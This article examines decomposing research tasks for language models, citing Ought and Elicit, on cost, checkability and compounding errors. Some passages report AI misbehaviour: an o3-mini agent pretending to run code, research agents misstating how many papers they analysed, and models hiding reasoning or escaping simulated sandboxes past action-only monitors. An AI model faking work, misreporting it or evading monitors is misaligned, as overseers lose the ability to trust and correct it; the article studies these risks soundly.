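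For a few simple questions about one paper, a single model call is now a sensible place to start. If errors come from tables, subgroups or details scattered across the paper, a search step or a second look at the source is worth trying. Ought's method of finding and repairing the weak step works just as well when the first version has only one step.

### Letting an agent choose the steps

When a task needs several steps, the builder has to decide whether to fix them in advance or let the model choose them. For questions about a single document, a capable model often chooses well. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) gave an agent six tools for finding text, tables and figures in long documents. The agent beat the best fixed program on one test and roughly matched it on another. It typically made only two tool calls per question. Smaller models gained less from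 choosing their own steps.

An agent is less dependable when a job requires doing the same thing many times. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution about an informal test in which Elicit's team asked several research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When the team asked the agents how many papers they had analysed, they typically replied that it wasn't 100. This anecdote comes from a company that sells an alternative, and it doesn't include counts. But the problem is easy to understand, because a polished report looks much the same whether it draws on 100 papers or 20.

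A written program can loop over the paragraphs of a text, as Ought's tutorial program does, so that the last paragraph gets the same treatment as the first, although the loop doesn't make the answers correct.

In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agents skip steps. They wrote checklists for 20 research tasks, with questions such as whether the agent had opened a source or used a code tool for a calculation. One task was to add up the points that Formula 1 drivers over 28 had scored in one race. An agent using GPT-4.1 got the right total but did the sum without the required code tool. One using GPT-4.1-mini followed nearly every step but got the answer wrong. One using o3-mini pretended to run the code and also got the answer wrong.

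Across a whole set of tasks, an agent can also follow fewer of the steps than another and still get as many answers right. On 15 tasks from an existing test, the o3-mini agent satisfied about 52% of the checklist and answered six tasks correctly, while the GPT-4.1-mini agent satisfied 71% and answered five correctly. With so few tasks, a difference of one answer isn't enough to tell which agent was more accurate. But the final answers alone would not have shown how differently the two agents worked.

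### Cost

Splitting a paper can use more or fewer tokens than reading it whole. Suppose a paper has 80 paragraphs of 100 tokens, and each call also needs 100 tokens of instructions. A single call uses 8,100 tokens, while separate calls for each paragraph use 16,000. Larger pieces reduce the overhead because the program repeats the instructions less often. In the *ChunkRank* experiments, splitting used only about 2% more tokens.

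The comparison changes when there are many questions. For 20 questions about the same paper, reading the whole paper each time takes 162,000 tokens. If a search that uses little compute can find 500 tokens of relevant text for each question, the answering calls need only 12,000. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* uses this approach because sending every publication to the model for every cell of a table would quickly become expensive. Putting all 20 questions in one call would need even fewer tokens, about 10,000, but the model would have to keep track of all of them at once.

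The steps don't all need the same model. Stuhlmüller expects more systems to use one strong model to plan the work and smaller ones for the simpler tasks. A builder who puts everything into one call pays the strong model's price for the whole text.

People's time usually costs more than the model calls, so extra steps are worth designing only if they noticeably improve the answers or make them easier to check.

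### What Ought's team built next

As models improved, Ought's team had to decide when written-out steps were still worth having. When Elicit became a separate company in September 2023, Ought's board sold it the lab's intellectual property, and Elicit raised $9 million. In February 2025, according to the timeline on Elicit's blog, it launched a product for systematic reviews, which try to find and combine all the relevant studies on a question.

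Elicit's literature review product is recognisably descended from Ought's programs. It searches for papers, screens them, extracts data and then writes a report. Since an update in May 2026, it can extract data from up to 40,000 papers, and each value links to the text, table or figure it came from. Elicit argues that general chatbots are unsuitable for such reviews because they don't follow a standard, documented process, and it describes the product as an application of process supervision.

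In May 2026, Prasad reported on Elicit's blog that extraction was 96% accurate "across 994 Cochrane reviews", which are systematic reviews of health research. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, gives the sample size for each stage: 888 reviews for search, but only 319 tasks from 28 reviews for extraction. If the tasks were independent, the 95% interval for extraction accuracy would be about 93% to 97%. Tasks from the same review probably aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

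A team from Pfizer and Elicit wrote the abstract. It included Ben Rachbach, who had chosen the tasks for Ought's case studies. The team scored extraction on methods, participants and treatments, which trial papers usually describe. Ought's adherence task was harder in this respect, because the answer usually wasn't in the paper. The abstract also doesn't compare the fixed stages with a single call to a strong model, so the result doesn't show whether the stages made the answers more accurate.

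Tang and colleagues report that Elicit found 95% of the studies in the Cochrane reviews. Independent results for search have been much less favourable. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*, an earlier test on four reviews, found that Elicit retrieved an average of 37.9% of the studies, with a range from 25.5% to 69.2%. Elicit has changed since then, and the tests used different reviews, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to improvement. Search matters a great deal in a program with fixed stages, because no later step can recover a paper that the search missed.

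### Who writes the steps now

In Elicit's systematic reviews, people still decide the main steps. Elicit's staff chose the order of the stages, and the user decides which studies to include and what to extract.

Elicit's newer research agent writes short programs to carry out research tasks. Jungwon Byun told The Cognitive Revolution that the company began rebuilding its product around agents in about March or April 2025. It designed a small programming language for them, with building blocks for common research tasks, to keep the reliability of a fixed process without losing the flexibility of current models. For a question about side effects, for example, the agent might write a program that screens a set of papers and then extracts the side effects from those that pass. Ordinary software runs the program, so every paper goes through the same process.

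People now build the individual tools, and a model often decides how to combine them. Ought had already suggested in April 2022 that the designer could split up a task, but that for larger problems the system could do so itself as it went along, since choosing a decomposition is another subtask.

In August 2026, Elicit reported that its agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations in a set of drug development decisions, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max. Elicit designed both the agent and the test, so this is weak evidence that its approach is better. But it does show that a company with good reason to favour handwritten steps has given up many of them.

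A builder can copy this arrangement on a small scale by having a coding agent write the program and a person read it before it runs. A short program with a loop over 100 papers is much easier to check than the record of an agent that made hundreds of separate decisions.

### What a person can check

If one call in a program saw only paragraph 12, nothing in paragraph 13 can have influenced its answer. A model's written reasoning doesn't guarantee this, because the model may have used something in the prompt without mentioning it.

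Stronger models make this guarantee weaker than it was in 2022. A model that learned about a well-known trial during training may answer from memory, even if the prompt contains only one paragraph. The trace shows what the model was able to read, but not whether it relied on it. A builder can test this by changing a fact in the paragraph, such as the number of patients who took every dose from 54 of 60 to 41 of 60, and running the call again. If the answer is still 54, the model probably isn't getting it from the paragraph.

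An agent's tool calls provide some of the same information. Stuhlmüller gave the example of a model that reads a new paper a few sections at a time. If the model never opened the methods section, a reader knows not to trust what it concludes about the methods. The reader needs only a record of what the model opened, not access to its private reasoning.

Some conclusions are almost impossible to check without a record of the steps. If a model reports that a paper contradicts some claim, a person can check by reading the paper. But if it reports that no paper contradicts the claim, the only support for that answer is a search that would probably have found such a paper if one existed.

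Citations help with more ordinary answers. In the *EviSearch* tests, the search agent gave a page and a quotation for every value, while the single-call version gave none. This difference is partly due to design, since a builder can require quotations from a single call too. A few lines of code can then check that each quotation appears in the paper.

Looking back on ICE, Byun said the team had learned that reading a model's steps from start to finish was an inefficient way to find problems. Working backwards from a wrong answer is quicker but requires an answer key. For cases without a key, Byun suggested looking for contradictions between conclusions, or changing an assumption to see how much the result depends on it. Stuhlmüller would like models to produce something like a certificate with their answers so that others could check the reasoning. Mathematics has formal proofs for this purpose,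 but he thinks such methods are badly underdeveloped in less exact fields.

Ought's developers always had an answer key, so their case studies can't show how well people would do without one. The closest evidence in the work that Reppert and colleagues reviewed is a 2022 study by Kaige Xie and colleagues, which found that people could better judge whether a model was right if they could ask it smaller questions related to the main one. This is encouraging, but judging a model's answer is much easier than supervising a long piece of research.

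### Faults inside the steps

Readable steps don't help much if the model carrying them out is deceptive. A participant in the August 2022 session raised this objection, and also asked why, if human feedback or time limits were enough to make a small model safe, they couldn't be applied to one large model without decomposition. Ought's answer relied on using smaller models, giving them narrower tasks and not training the parts together.

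The part about size no longer holds up well, because builders now often use very strong models inside their programs, especially for planning. A small model can still select paragraphs, but the model that designs the research usually has to be capable. Narrowness still helps, because a call that receives one paragraph and can only answer "yes" or "no" has little opportunity to do harm, and its input may not show what the answer is for. The planning model is given much more information, so a person with limited time should check its work first.

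Another drawback of using the same model for every step is that it may make the same mistake each time. Stuhlmüller often has a model from one company check the work of another, and finds that this improves the results but doubles or triples the cost of those tasks.

A more ordinary problem is that errors add up. EleutherAI, a research group, showed this by giving GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets and having it either write out each step of the calculation or give only the answer.

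| Minimum number of operations in a row | Steps written out | Answer only |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Accuracy fell faster than it would have if each extra operation had carried the same 34% risk of error, which would have given 44% and then 29%. So the steps themselves must also have become harder, or the model more likely to lose its place. Mismatched brackets were common in the longer calculations. Still, writing out the steps always improved accuracy greatly, by a factor of about four on the easiest problems and almost 11 on the hardest.

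Splitting up a problem is useful only if the model can do the parts. In this experiment the model wrote all its steps in a single response. EleutherAI also tried problems in which separate calls worked out parts of the answer and other calls combined them. Accuracy was lower and dropped even faster, from 22% to 6% to 1%, though direct answers were less accurate still. On more difficult word problems, examples with worked reasoning didn't help, and the model did little better than guessing.

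Current models make far fewer mistakes per step, but long chains still need very high accuracy at each step. If each step is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the answer, a chain of 20 steps succeeds about 82% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 98% of the time.

This is less of a problem for programs like Ought's, which made most of their calls in parallel. A long chain needs checks along the way, such as returning to the source to correct extracted values.

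Stuhlmüller sees an advantage in passing words between steps instead of a model's internal numbers. If a word is slightly off, the next step can still recover the intended word, so small errors don't build up. This works for a spelling mistake or an awkward phrase. But if one step gives the number of patients who dropped out as 45 when it was 54, the sentence is still clear, and nothing in it shows the next step that the number is wrong.

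A model may answer every part of a question correctly and still fail to combine the answers. In work from 2022 that Reppert and colleagues reviewed, Ofir Press and colleagues found that a model got about 40% of questions wrong even when it could answer all the smaller questions involved. Having the model ask and answer the smaller questions first reduced these failures. Stronger models may need less of this help, so a builder should test whether it still improves the answers.

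### Reasoning that nobody sees

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, found that the ability to reason silently closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

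If a model's written reasoning reveals less about how it reached an answer, separate steps become more valuable as evidence, because people can still inspect the inputs and outputs of each call. A builder can also decide what information each call receives, however the model processes it internally.

But stronger models also weaken the case for written-out steps in two ways. If a model can solve the whole problem without writing out steps, splitting it up may not improve accuracy, and many builders won't bother. A stronger model can also do more hidden reasoning within a single step. Ought wanted each step to be small enough for a person to understand, but even a step with a short prompt and a one-word answer may no longer be that small.

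Records of what a model did can't completely replace its written reasoning either. The UK institute told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain them. Recent models more often got past a monitor that was shown only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. For high-stakes work, it therefore makes sense to keep both the record of each call and whatever reasoning the model provides.

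### Ought's forecast in hindsight

In January 2023, Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to perform better than process supervision unless someone built the infrastructure for process supervision to scale. They seem to have been right about training. Stuhlmüller told The Cognitive Revolution that today's models all learn mainly from outcomes. He thinks AI companies often grade the reasoning that appears in a final answer but do little to evaluate the process behind it, though he stressed that this was speculation.

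The condition in the forecast is harder to assess. Much of the infrastructure that Ought wanted now exists, including trace viewers and agents that can write and run their own programs, but it arrived alongside outcome-based training and didn't replace it. Outcome-trained models made many of these tools practical, because they write the programs.

Ought's earlier predictions were more cautious. In April 2022, it expected most systems to end up somewhere between process-based and outcome-based, and this describes Elicit well today. Elicit uses models trained on outcomes but runs them inside a process that people can inspect.

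Ought also predicted that if advanced AI caused trouble, people would probably switch to process-based systems for their most important decisions, provided those systems were good enough by then. Elicit's customers are slight evidence for this. They include seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies, which have to justify their claims to regulators and so have a practical reason to want a documented process. But they may have chosen Elicit for its search or its price, and nobody trained the models inside it step by step.
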